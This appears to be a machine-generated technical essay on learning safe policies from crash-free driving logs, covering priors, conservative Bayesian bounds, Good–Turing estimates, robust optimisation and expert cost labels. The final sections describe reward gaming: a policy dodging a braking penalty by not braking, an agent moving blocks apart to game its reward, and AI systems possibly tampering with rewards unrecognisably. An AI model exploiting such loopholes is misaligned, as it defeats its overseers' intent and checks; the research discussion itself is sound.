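An engineer worried about being wrong about p can apply CVaR to the posterior as well as to the trips, as *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for learners that gather their own experience. Averaging over the worst 5% of the posterior lowers the fast route's estimate from −57.3 to about −259 and the slow route's from 7.0 to about 4.0, so the slow route is still the better choice.

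### How accurate the prior has to be

If the slow route never crashes, the two routes are equally good when

p = α · (10 − 8)/(10 − R) = 0.01 × 2/1,010

or about one in 50,500. Above this break-even probability, the slow route is the right choice. The fast route's true rate of one in 2,000 is 25 times higher, and any estimate between one in 100 and one in 50,000 leads to the same decision. An order-of-magnitude judgement can therefore be enough.

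If the slow route can also crash, the two routes break even when the fast route's crash probability is higher by about one in 50,500. The assumed severity matters as much as the probability. If a crash returned −100, the break-even would be one in 5,500, and if it returned −10,000, about one in 500,000. Lowering α to 0.001 would change nothing on the unaltered log, but once p is above zero, it moves the break-even to one in 505,000.

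Besides choosing a reasonable prior mean, the engineer has to say how firmly they hold it. In the next table, the fast route's prior mean stays at one in 1,000 while a + b, the length of the imaginary record, varies. The slow route's estimate is still 7.0.

| Imaginary trips behind the prior | Crash rate after 500 clean trips | Fast route's CVaR at level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 51,000 | 8.0 |
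| 100 | 1 in 6,000 | −6.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 | −57.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 | −86.2 |

If the prior is equivalent to only ten imaginary trips, 500 real trips without a catastrophe outweigh it, and the learner takes the fast route. Such a prior gives most of its weight to catastrophe rates near zero and a little to very high rates, and those 500 trips rule out the high ones.

Winkler and colleagues consider a realistic case in which an established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. They took the old rate as the prior mean and allowed a 5% chance that the new agent was more than five times as risky. The beta distribution that fits this seemingly modest judgement carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. After updating on the 167 observed patients, the estimated risk fell from 0.15% to 0.022%.

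### Accident records, fault analysis and similar systems

General accident statistics are an obvious source for a prior, but crash rates depend on what counts as a crash. SHRP 2 recorded about one crash per 3,500 trips, including light contacts. Its trips averaged 6.5 miles, so the general US rate of one crash per 530,000 miles would mean one in about 82,000 trips. The break-even probability lies between these two rates, so an engineer who considers the slow route safe would choose differently depending on which rate they used. The SHRP 2 rate also doesn't match a return of −1,000, since many of its crashes were minor. Both rates average over all kinds of road, so they give no reason to treat the two routes differently.

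Fault analysis can supply that reason. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, modelled an underwater robot that turns valves. Their model has layers for normal states, unsafe states such as muddy water, and failures. Engineers identify the unsafe states and failures with methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the combination of events that would cause it. For the fast route, the combination might be a queue just beyond the blind bend and a driver who brakes too late. If one trip in 20 meets a queue and one driver in 100 then fails to stop, the crash rate is one in 2,000. The log can provide the first number, since 500 trips would include about 25 queues. The second still requires judgement, but on a much narrower question. If the slow route has no blind bend, that is also a stated reason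 to give it a lower prior. The analysis covers only the causes that someone thought of, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues list insufficient safety analysis among the weaknesses of their approach.

They give another reason why failure data are missing. Makers normally redesign a robot after it fails catastrophically, so the record of the failure describes a machine that no longer exists. Evidence from earlier versions and similar systems can still inform a prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews methods that assume a software change was an improvement and use the old version's safe operation as evidence about the new one.

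Whatever the prior's source, adding n to the beta distribution assumes that any crash would have appeared in the log. If a curator deleted every crash, the log would be clean at any crash rate, so the engineer should leave the prior unchanged. An engineer who updated anyway would bring a Beta(1, 999) prior below the break-even after 49,500 curated trips. The update also applies only to the operators' own crash rate, not to that of a policy that brakes later.

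### Taking the worst of many priors

Few engineers could justify an exact beta distribution as their prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the details of the prior can seriously affect the conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It then finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

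Zhao, Robu and colleagues use one number, the engineer's confidence θ that the failure cannot happen at all. The worst prior puts the remaining probability on a single crash rate of about 1/(n + 1), which is low enough for n clean trips to hide but high enough to do damage. The estimated crash rate is then at most

(1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1)) · (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

where the last factor is close to 0.37. They tested this on simulated missions with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 for each step in muddy water. With θ = 0.9 and no failures in 49 missions, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000. It was about three times too high, so it erred on the safe side.

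For the van, 90% confidence that each route is crash-free gives estimates of 1.8 for the fast route and −0.2 for the slow one, so the learner again takes the fast route. With 99% confidence in the slow route, its estimate rises to 7.3 and the learner takes it instead. The learner would keep choosing the slow route until the engineer was about 96% sure that the fast route is crash-free.

If the engineer does not automatically take the worst estimate, the range of possible estimates is wide. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) calculate both ends of this range in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*. An engineer who is 90% confident that the fast route crashes less than once in 10,000 trips, and then sees 500 trips without a crash, could justify any estimate from zero to about one in 5,600. That range includes the break-even probability.

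Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. They found that if the log records that the monitor failed but not how, attempts to use the data conservatively can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Counting events that happened once

Good–Turing estimation needs no prior. It estimates the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet in the data, by

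(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

A kind of event with probability q appears exactly once in n + 1 trips with probability (n + 1) · q(1 − q)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves q(1 − q)ⁿ, the probability that it is absent from n trips and occurs on the next. Summing this over all kinds of event gives the expected unseen mass. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, applied a version of the method to the words that follow a given phrase. Its estimates were 6% to 14% below the measured rate of new continuations.

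A driving log is less suitable. In the original two-route log, all 500 fast trips return 10, so they count as one kind of trip and the estimated unseen mass is zero. If returns were recorded to six decimal places, every trip might be unique and the estimate would be 100%. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the method to decide when to stop rerunning a clustering algorithm, also cautions that the estimate can vary a lot when the sample is small. On the fast route, the crash adds one in 500 to the estimate in the 19.5% of logs that contain exactly one crash, and nothing in the others. Like the estimated CVaR, the result is right on average but understates the risk in most logs.

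The method is more useful for hazards than for returns. If the operators met four one-off surprises in 500 fast trips, such as a fallen branch or an escaped horse, the chance of a new kind of surprise on the next trip is about 0.8%. If one in 20 of these new surprises ends in a crash, the crash rate is one in 2,500 and the fast route's CVaR is −30.4. A slow route with no one-off surprises would keep its CVaR of 8. Here the log provides evidence for treating the routes differently, although the engineer has to supply the one-in-20 figure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations seen fewer than some chosen number of times, to estimate how much of a system's future use will fall outside well-covered data.

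### Worst cases that include unseen outcomes

Robust optimisation considers every distribution within some distance r of the logged one and plans for the worst of them. A common family of distances compares logged frequencies pᵢ with alternative ones qᵢ:

Σ pᵢ · φ(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where φ is a convex function that is zero when the two are equal. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the convention for an outcome with pᵢ = 0. It adds qᵢ times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows.

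That limit determines whether distributions in the set can give an unseen crash any probability. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with φ(t) = t · ln t − t + 1, the limit is infinite, so none can. CVaR's adversary has the same restriction. For total variation, with φ(t) = |t − 1|, the limit is 1, so distributions in the set can give an unseen crash a positive probability, up to a certain bound. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review, calls giving probability to an unseen scenario "popping" it.

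The engineer still has to choose r. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* provides a formula based on sample size. With φ(t) = t − 1 − ln t, which can also pop a crash, two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, it gives r = 1.92/n and allows a crash probability of about 1.92/n. This is the rule of three with a smaller constant. On 500 trips per route, the CVaRs are −377.2 and −378.5, and the learner takes the fast route once more. (The formula is for large samples and may be inaccurate when one outcome has a count of zero.)

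Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, proves that for distances that can pop outcomes, estimating the worst case can take an arbitrarily large amount of data if the set is limited to outcomes that can happen. Such a set must include extremely rare outcomes but exclude impossible ones, and telling the two apart may take any number of trips. The difficulty goes away if the set may include impossible outcomes too, but then it admits a crash on the slow route as readily as on the fast one.

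### Few uses in offline learning

Few offline methods appear to put an explicit prior on a catastrophe missing from the log, even among the Bayesian methods of 2025 and 2026. The theory behind 1R2R would allow one. Rigter and colleagues start from a posterior over possible models of the environment and average them into a single model, so if the prior gave some probability to a crash, the averaged model would too. In practice, however, they approximate the posterior with an ensemble whose members all learn from the same log.

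Explicit priors are common in online learning, where the agent gathers its own data. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) both use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes and gives each possible next state an imaginary count. An offline learner could use the same prior, but a default version would be arbitrary. With a count of 1 for each of 1,000 possible outcomes and 500 logged trips, every unseen outcome gets a probability of one in 1,500. If one of these outcomes is a crash, the estimated crash rate is one in 1,500. If the engineer instead lists 20 kinds of crash, it becomes about one in 75.

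Recent Bayesian work on offline learning has mostly dealt with unseen actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) illustrates its approach with a choice between two options, one missing from the log. The Bayesian agent allows that the missing option may be better or worse, tries it briefly after deployment and keeps whichever option gives more reward. It does slightly worse than a pessimistic agent when the missing option is bad and much better when it is good. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours agents that keep several hypotheses about the environment and revise them through experience.

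This works when a bad trial does little harm and a few trials are informative, but neither is true of the fast route. The van would have a 61% chance of making another 1,000 trips on it without a crash, and the first informative trial would be a crash, which loses 1,000 points.

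## Can experts supply the costs that the log does not show?

To set a prior, someone has to estimate how often the fast route leads to a crash. Many drivers could not do that, but they could watch a van enter the blind bend at 50 mph and call it dangerous. Cost labels let a learner use this kind of judgement even if no logged trip ended in a crash.

### What an expert can specify

| What the expert specifies | Example for the van | What the learner still needs |
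|---|---|---|
| Severity of an outcome | A crash returns −1,000 | Where crashes happen and how often |
| Forbidden region | Never enter the blind bend above 30 mph | A good policy that obeys the rule |
| Cost on a precursor | 5 points for following within one second | How often each policy does this |
| Verdict on a whole trip | "Unsafe" | Which moments made the trip unsafe |

An expert's rating of crash severity does not help by itself, because the crash rate estimated from the log is still zero. The other expert labels can change a decision even when the log contains no crashes. Judging whole trips takes experts the least effort. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) needed only such judgments, whereas some earlier methods needed a label for every state.

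An engineer can subtract the cost c from the reward, so that the critic learns the distribution of returns with the cost included. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the two apart and train a separate cost critic, which estimates the total cost C that a policy will incur. The learner then maximises its return while keeping C below a limit d. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract λ·C from the learner's objective and adjust λ after each round:

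λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and gives the cost more weight against the reward. A hard constraint forbids certain actions whatever their reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) infers a hard constraint from experts' behaviour and turns it into a function that limits a robot's controls to those that keep it in the permitted region.

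Suppose an expert distrusts the fast route and subtracts 3 points from the return of every trip on it. All 500 logged fast trips now return 7, the slow ones still return 8, and the learner takes the slow route. This is the right choice, but a risk-neutral learner would make it too, and changing α has no effect, because the critic predicts 7 for the fast route at every quantile level. The expert has already weighed a rare crash against the time saved, which is the trade-off the critic was meant to learn.

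A 3-point penalty on the fast route also implies a crash rate, even if the expert did not have one in mind. With a crash return of −1,000, the implied rate is one in 34,000 for a learner that maximises CVaR at level 0.01 and one in 337 for a learner that maximises the mean.

The next table compares ways of using a label on the fast route. For the separate cost, each fast trip has a cost of 1, the average cost is limited to 0.1 per trip, and the learner takes the fast route as often as that limit allows.

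| Use of the label | Trips on the fast route | True CVaR at level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 1 point in the reward | 100% | −40.5 |
| Charge of 3 points in the reward | 0% | 8 |
| Separate cost with a limit of 0.1 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Hard constraint against the fast route | 0% | 8 |

### Why labelling the log adds little

An expert could label every step in the log. At ten minutes per trip, the 500 fast trips would take 83 hours to watch, and the expert would probably mark nearly every step safe, since competent drivers made these trips and none crashed. A classifier trained only on "safe" labels minimizes its loss by predicting "safe" everywhere, including for behaviour outside the log. A cost critic that relies on this classifier will estimate a cost of zero for every policy.

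Labels on logged trips are more useful if the log contains near-misses, because their frequency can then be counted and the expert has to estimate only the expected loss from each one. Suppose that on 25 of the 500 fast trips the van stopped just short of the queue, and that one near-miss in 100 would end in a crash. The expected loss per near-miss is then 1,010/100 = 10.1 points. If the expert subtracts this amount from each near-miss trip, the fast route's estimated mean is 9.495, which equals the true mean. Its estimated CVaR at level 0.01 is −0.1, which is far above the true −40.5 but low enough for the learner to choose the slow route.

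However, if 1% of slow trips also had a near-miss, near-misses would make up the worst 1% of trips on both routes, and the fast route would again lead by 2 points. A separate cost critic that estimates the average cost would still show that near-misses are five times as common on the fast route.

### Asking about trips that never happened

Experts can add more if they judge behaviour that is not in the log. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this called ReQueST. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses the model to generate hypothetical trajectories for a person to label. It generates four types:

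- trajectories on which its current reward models disagree
- trajectories with a high predicted reward, in case the prediction is wrong
- trajectories with a low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- trajectories that differ most from those already labelled

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The reward for a step is then

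P(good) · R_good + P(neutral) · R_neutral + P(unsafe) · R_unsafe

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. The reward was 1 for the goal, −10 for the trap and 0 elsewhere. During training, the agent always started in the corner far from the trap and rarely came near it. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. In two rival methods, the user was asked only about trajectories from the training environment. Those methods learned about no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

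This test made hypothetical questions unusually easy. A program with access to the true reward answered in place of a human user. Each question was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere in the square, so it could land in the trap without the model predicting a path there. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that questions limited to realistic trajectories should fail. In a car-racing game, realistic questions worked best, partly because people can find unrealistic ones hard to interpret. But that game's model was trained on random driving, which presumably included many trips off the road. Reddy and colleagues suggested that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random data.

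*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and their recordings were used to train a model that generates video. Contractors then spent ten hours watching generated clips and drawing curves to rate each moment, with negative values near the edge. The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A conventional learner collected all three, but only after falling off more than 900 times.

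The contractors sometimes fell off too. To check whether those falls affected the agent's safety, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained one, retrained the video model and collected new feedback. Safety did not change significantly, so the agent had learned to avoid a catastrophe that was missing from its log.

This is encouraging, but the recordings differed from a log of competent operators at work. The contractors had instructions to explore thoroughly, so they presumably often walked close to the edge, and the feedback penalised closeness to the edge as well as falling. The filtered log contained no catastrophes, but it probably still contained close approaches. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends to some extent on such near-misses. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate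 states between a safe grip and a broken cup.

The edge was also a visible hazard, and stepping over it always led to a fall, whereas a trip on the fast route seldom ends in a crash. An expert who sees a generated clip of the van hitting a queue will mark it unsafe, but ReQueST selects clips for being informative, so the number of such clips can't be used to estimate how often queues form. Reddy and colleagues' planner also uses only the expected next state, which on the fast route is very close to the state in an ordinary trip.

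### Novel trajectories and bad examples

People have limited time for labelling. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, therefore ask only about novel trajectories. Their agent learns by trial and error, and an evaluator sees a trajectory only if it contains enough states that are absent from earlier feedback. The evaluator marks a segment, which can be as long as the whole episode, as unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. A classifier gives every state in the segment the same label. With enough data, it estimates the probability that a state is safe as

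(appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments)

and treats the state as unsafe if the result is below one half. A harmless state that appears mostly in bad segments gets the wrong label. An unsafe state can't appear in a safe segment if the evaluator makes no mistakes, so the classifier errs only on the side of caution.

For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, verdicts on whole episodes were enough. The robot broke the limit on 0.06% of steps and earned a reward of 2,113 on average. The best run of a learner given the true cost broke it on 0.42% of steps and earned 2,787. In seven of 11 tasks, the method came within about 80% of such a learner's performance. A script used the true cost to generate all the feedback, so the experiments did not test the effect of human error.

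When a log has no crashes and only "safe" labels, the classifier's formula assigns every logged state a safety probability of 1. Asking experts about novel trajectories would not reveal the danger of the fast route either, because the log contains 500 trips on it, and a trip becomes novel only when something starts to go wrong. This method works better for unfamiliar actions, such as entering the bend at 50 mph.

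Other methods learn costs from examples of bad behaviour. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, used 50 "non-preferred" trajectories, which earned high returns but broke safety limits, and 200 unlabelled trajectories of mixed quality. SafeMIL fits a cost to each state and action so that groups of non-preferred trajectories have a higher average cost than groups of unlabelled ones. The policy then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, each with a weight of

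w = exp(−total cost / β)

Across six simulated tasks, the paper reports median safety performance 3.7 times better than the best rival's, although a rival was safer in one of the navigation tasks.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, used similar data but added a cost critic. The policy balances imitation against the critic's estimate. In one navigation task, performance gradually declined as they reduced the number of non-preferred trajectories from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but OSIL still did better than the methods it was compared with.

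A catastrophe-free log may contain no such trajectories, in which case neither method can learn a cost. Crash records that include the movements these methods need are hard to obtain, although Burnwal and colleagues argue that bad examples, such as vehicle accidents, often arise naturally. If the log contains near-misses, an expert could pick out the 50 most worrying trips instead. The learned cost would then distinguish near-misses from ordinary driving, which may be enough to keep a policy away from the situations that lead to crashes.

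### What the operators declined to do

Operators can also reveal a danger through their choices. In the earlier example, the fast route is dangerous only on ice. Suppose the log records the temperature, and that 100 of its 1,000 trips took place on ice. All 100 used the slow route, although the fast route's logged returns on other days were 2 points higher. Operators who were indifferent between the routes would almost never choose the slow one on every icy trip. They probably knew of a danger, even though the log contains no crashes.

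Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a method based on this idea. It takes the reward as known and alternates between two steps. First, it trains a policy to earn as much as possible within the current constraint. Then it chooses the cost function c that best separates this policy from the experts, by maximising

(policy's total cost under c) − (experts' total cost under c)

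Behaviour that earns a high reward but that the experts avoided gets a high cost. Kim and colleagues prove that if the true constraint is among the candidates, enough rounds will produce a policy that earns at least as much reward as the experts and is almost as safe.

Being as safe as the experts is not enough in the original two-route log. The operators took the fast route on half their trips, and the basic version of the method lets the learner incur as much cost as they did. If c assigns a cost of 1 to each fast trip, the limit is 0.5 per trip, and the learner takes the fast route half the time. Its CVaR is then −17.2, the same as that of an exact copy of the operators. A learner cannot infer a danger from the choices of operators who accept it or do not know about it.

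Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply similar reasoning to small changes in behaviour. Their method uses only safe demonstrations to learn how the system moves, then generates nearby trajectories that would have a higher reward. If the experts' behaviour was already locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would have increased the reward, these trajectories must break some constraint. The method therefore uses them as synthetic examples of unsafe behaviour. If every van enters the blind bend at 30 mph, although 33 mph would save time, the method would treat 33 mph as unsafe. This is the kind of small change that O-RAAC's actor might otherwise make. In simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues report better safety than earlier offline methods, which also needed data from policies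 that might break the constraint.

This inference goes wrong if the operators had another reason for their choices. They might enter the bend at 30 mph because a company manual says to, or avoid a street because it has nowhere to park. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) notes that it is in general impossible to identify policies that are certain to be unsafe without knowing what the operators were trying to achieve. For example, if the operators' reward were zero for everything, they would have nothing to gain from any route, so avoiding one would not be evidence of danger.

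The inferred constraints can also forbid too much. Many constraints fit the same demonstrations, and according to Kim and colleagues, earlier methods often forbade everything that the experts did not do. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example with two simulated experts, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rock. Both avoided water, and the algorithm correctly marked it as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. Similarly, an algorithm might mark a district as dangerous because the vans have never had a delivery there.

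Kim and colleagues address this by combining demonstrations from experts who have different goals but follow the same safety rules, so that fewer harmless places remain unvisited. But identifying the constraint exactly can take a very large number of different experts. One condition they prove sufficient requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must give up some reward to obey the constraint. A map with 100 places and four directions of travel would need 400 such policies to meet this condition.

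An agent that learns a probability of safety instead of a strict ban may still choose unsafe actions. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) warns that if actions outside the demonstrations have an estimated probability of safety of about one half, a high reward can still lead the agent to choose them.

### Missed hazards, inconsistent labels and loopholes

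Experts can label only the hazards they think of or see. An expert who has never imagined a fallen tree around a bend will not specify a cost for it, and a model trained on a log without fallen trees is unlikely to generate one for the expert to label.

Generated questions can still correct other oversights. In ReQueST's navigation task, the early reward model wrongly predicted that continuing past the goal would earn more reward. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward went past the goal, so the user saw the error and corrected it.

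A cost on a precursor can also cover many hazards that nobody listed. If the expert assigns a cost to entering the bend too fast to stop within the visible distance, the van will slow down enough to stop for a fallen tree as well as for a queue. That cost would do much less to prevent a crash caused by a burst tyre.

Another objection is that people label inconsistently. Chirra and colleagues use yes-or-no labels because people give these more consistently than numbers, and set a fixed rule for when a segment counts as unsafe. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL still worked when some trajectories labelled non-preferred were not high-cost.

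But a critic that focuses on the lower tail can be very sensitive to the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert means to subtract 3 points from every fast trip, but misses 10% of them and wrongly penalizes 1% of slow trips by the same amount. The estimated CVaR at level 0.01 is 7 for the fast route and 5 for the slow route, because the wrongly penalized trips make up the slow route's worst 1%. The learner therefore takes the fast route. A risk-neutral learner would correctly take the slow route, because its mean is 7.97 and the fast route's is 7.3.

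The engineer can avoid this by averaging the labels before training the critic, as ReQueST does when it weights each reward by the predicted probability of its label. The average penalty is 2.7 points on the fast route and 0.03 on the slow one, so the slow route scores better at every α. Averaging works for labelling mistakes but not for real near-misses, because it would spread their penalty over all trips and remove it from the tail.

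A policy can also avoid a cost without becoming safer. Suppose the expert penalizes hard braking because it often accompanies a near-miss. The policy can avoid the penalty by not braking for the queue, and a critic trained on a crash-free log will predict no loss from doing so. Penalizing the van for having too little room to stop, whether or not it brakes, would prevent this.

Human feedback can stop an agent from exploiting some loopholes in its reward. In a second task by Rahtz and colleagues, a conventional learner's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and the learner moved the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST's agent, which learned from people's judgements of the clips, was the only one that could do the task, although it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first task.

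Reviewing the trajectories with the highest predicted reward can expose other loopholes before deployment, but only if the reviewers recognise what is wrong. Rahtz and colleagues expect that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards that people cannot recognise. Reviewers can also be misled by a simple driving clip, because if there is no queue beyond the bend, a van that would brake too late for one looks the same as a van that would brake in time.
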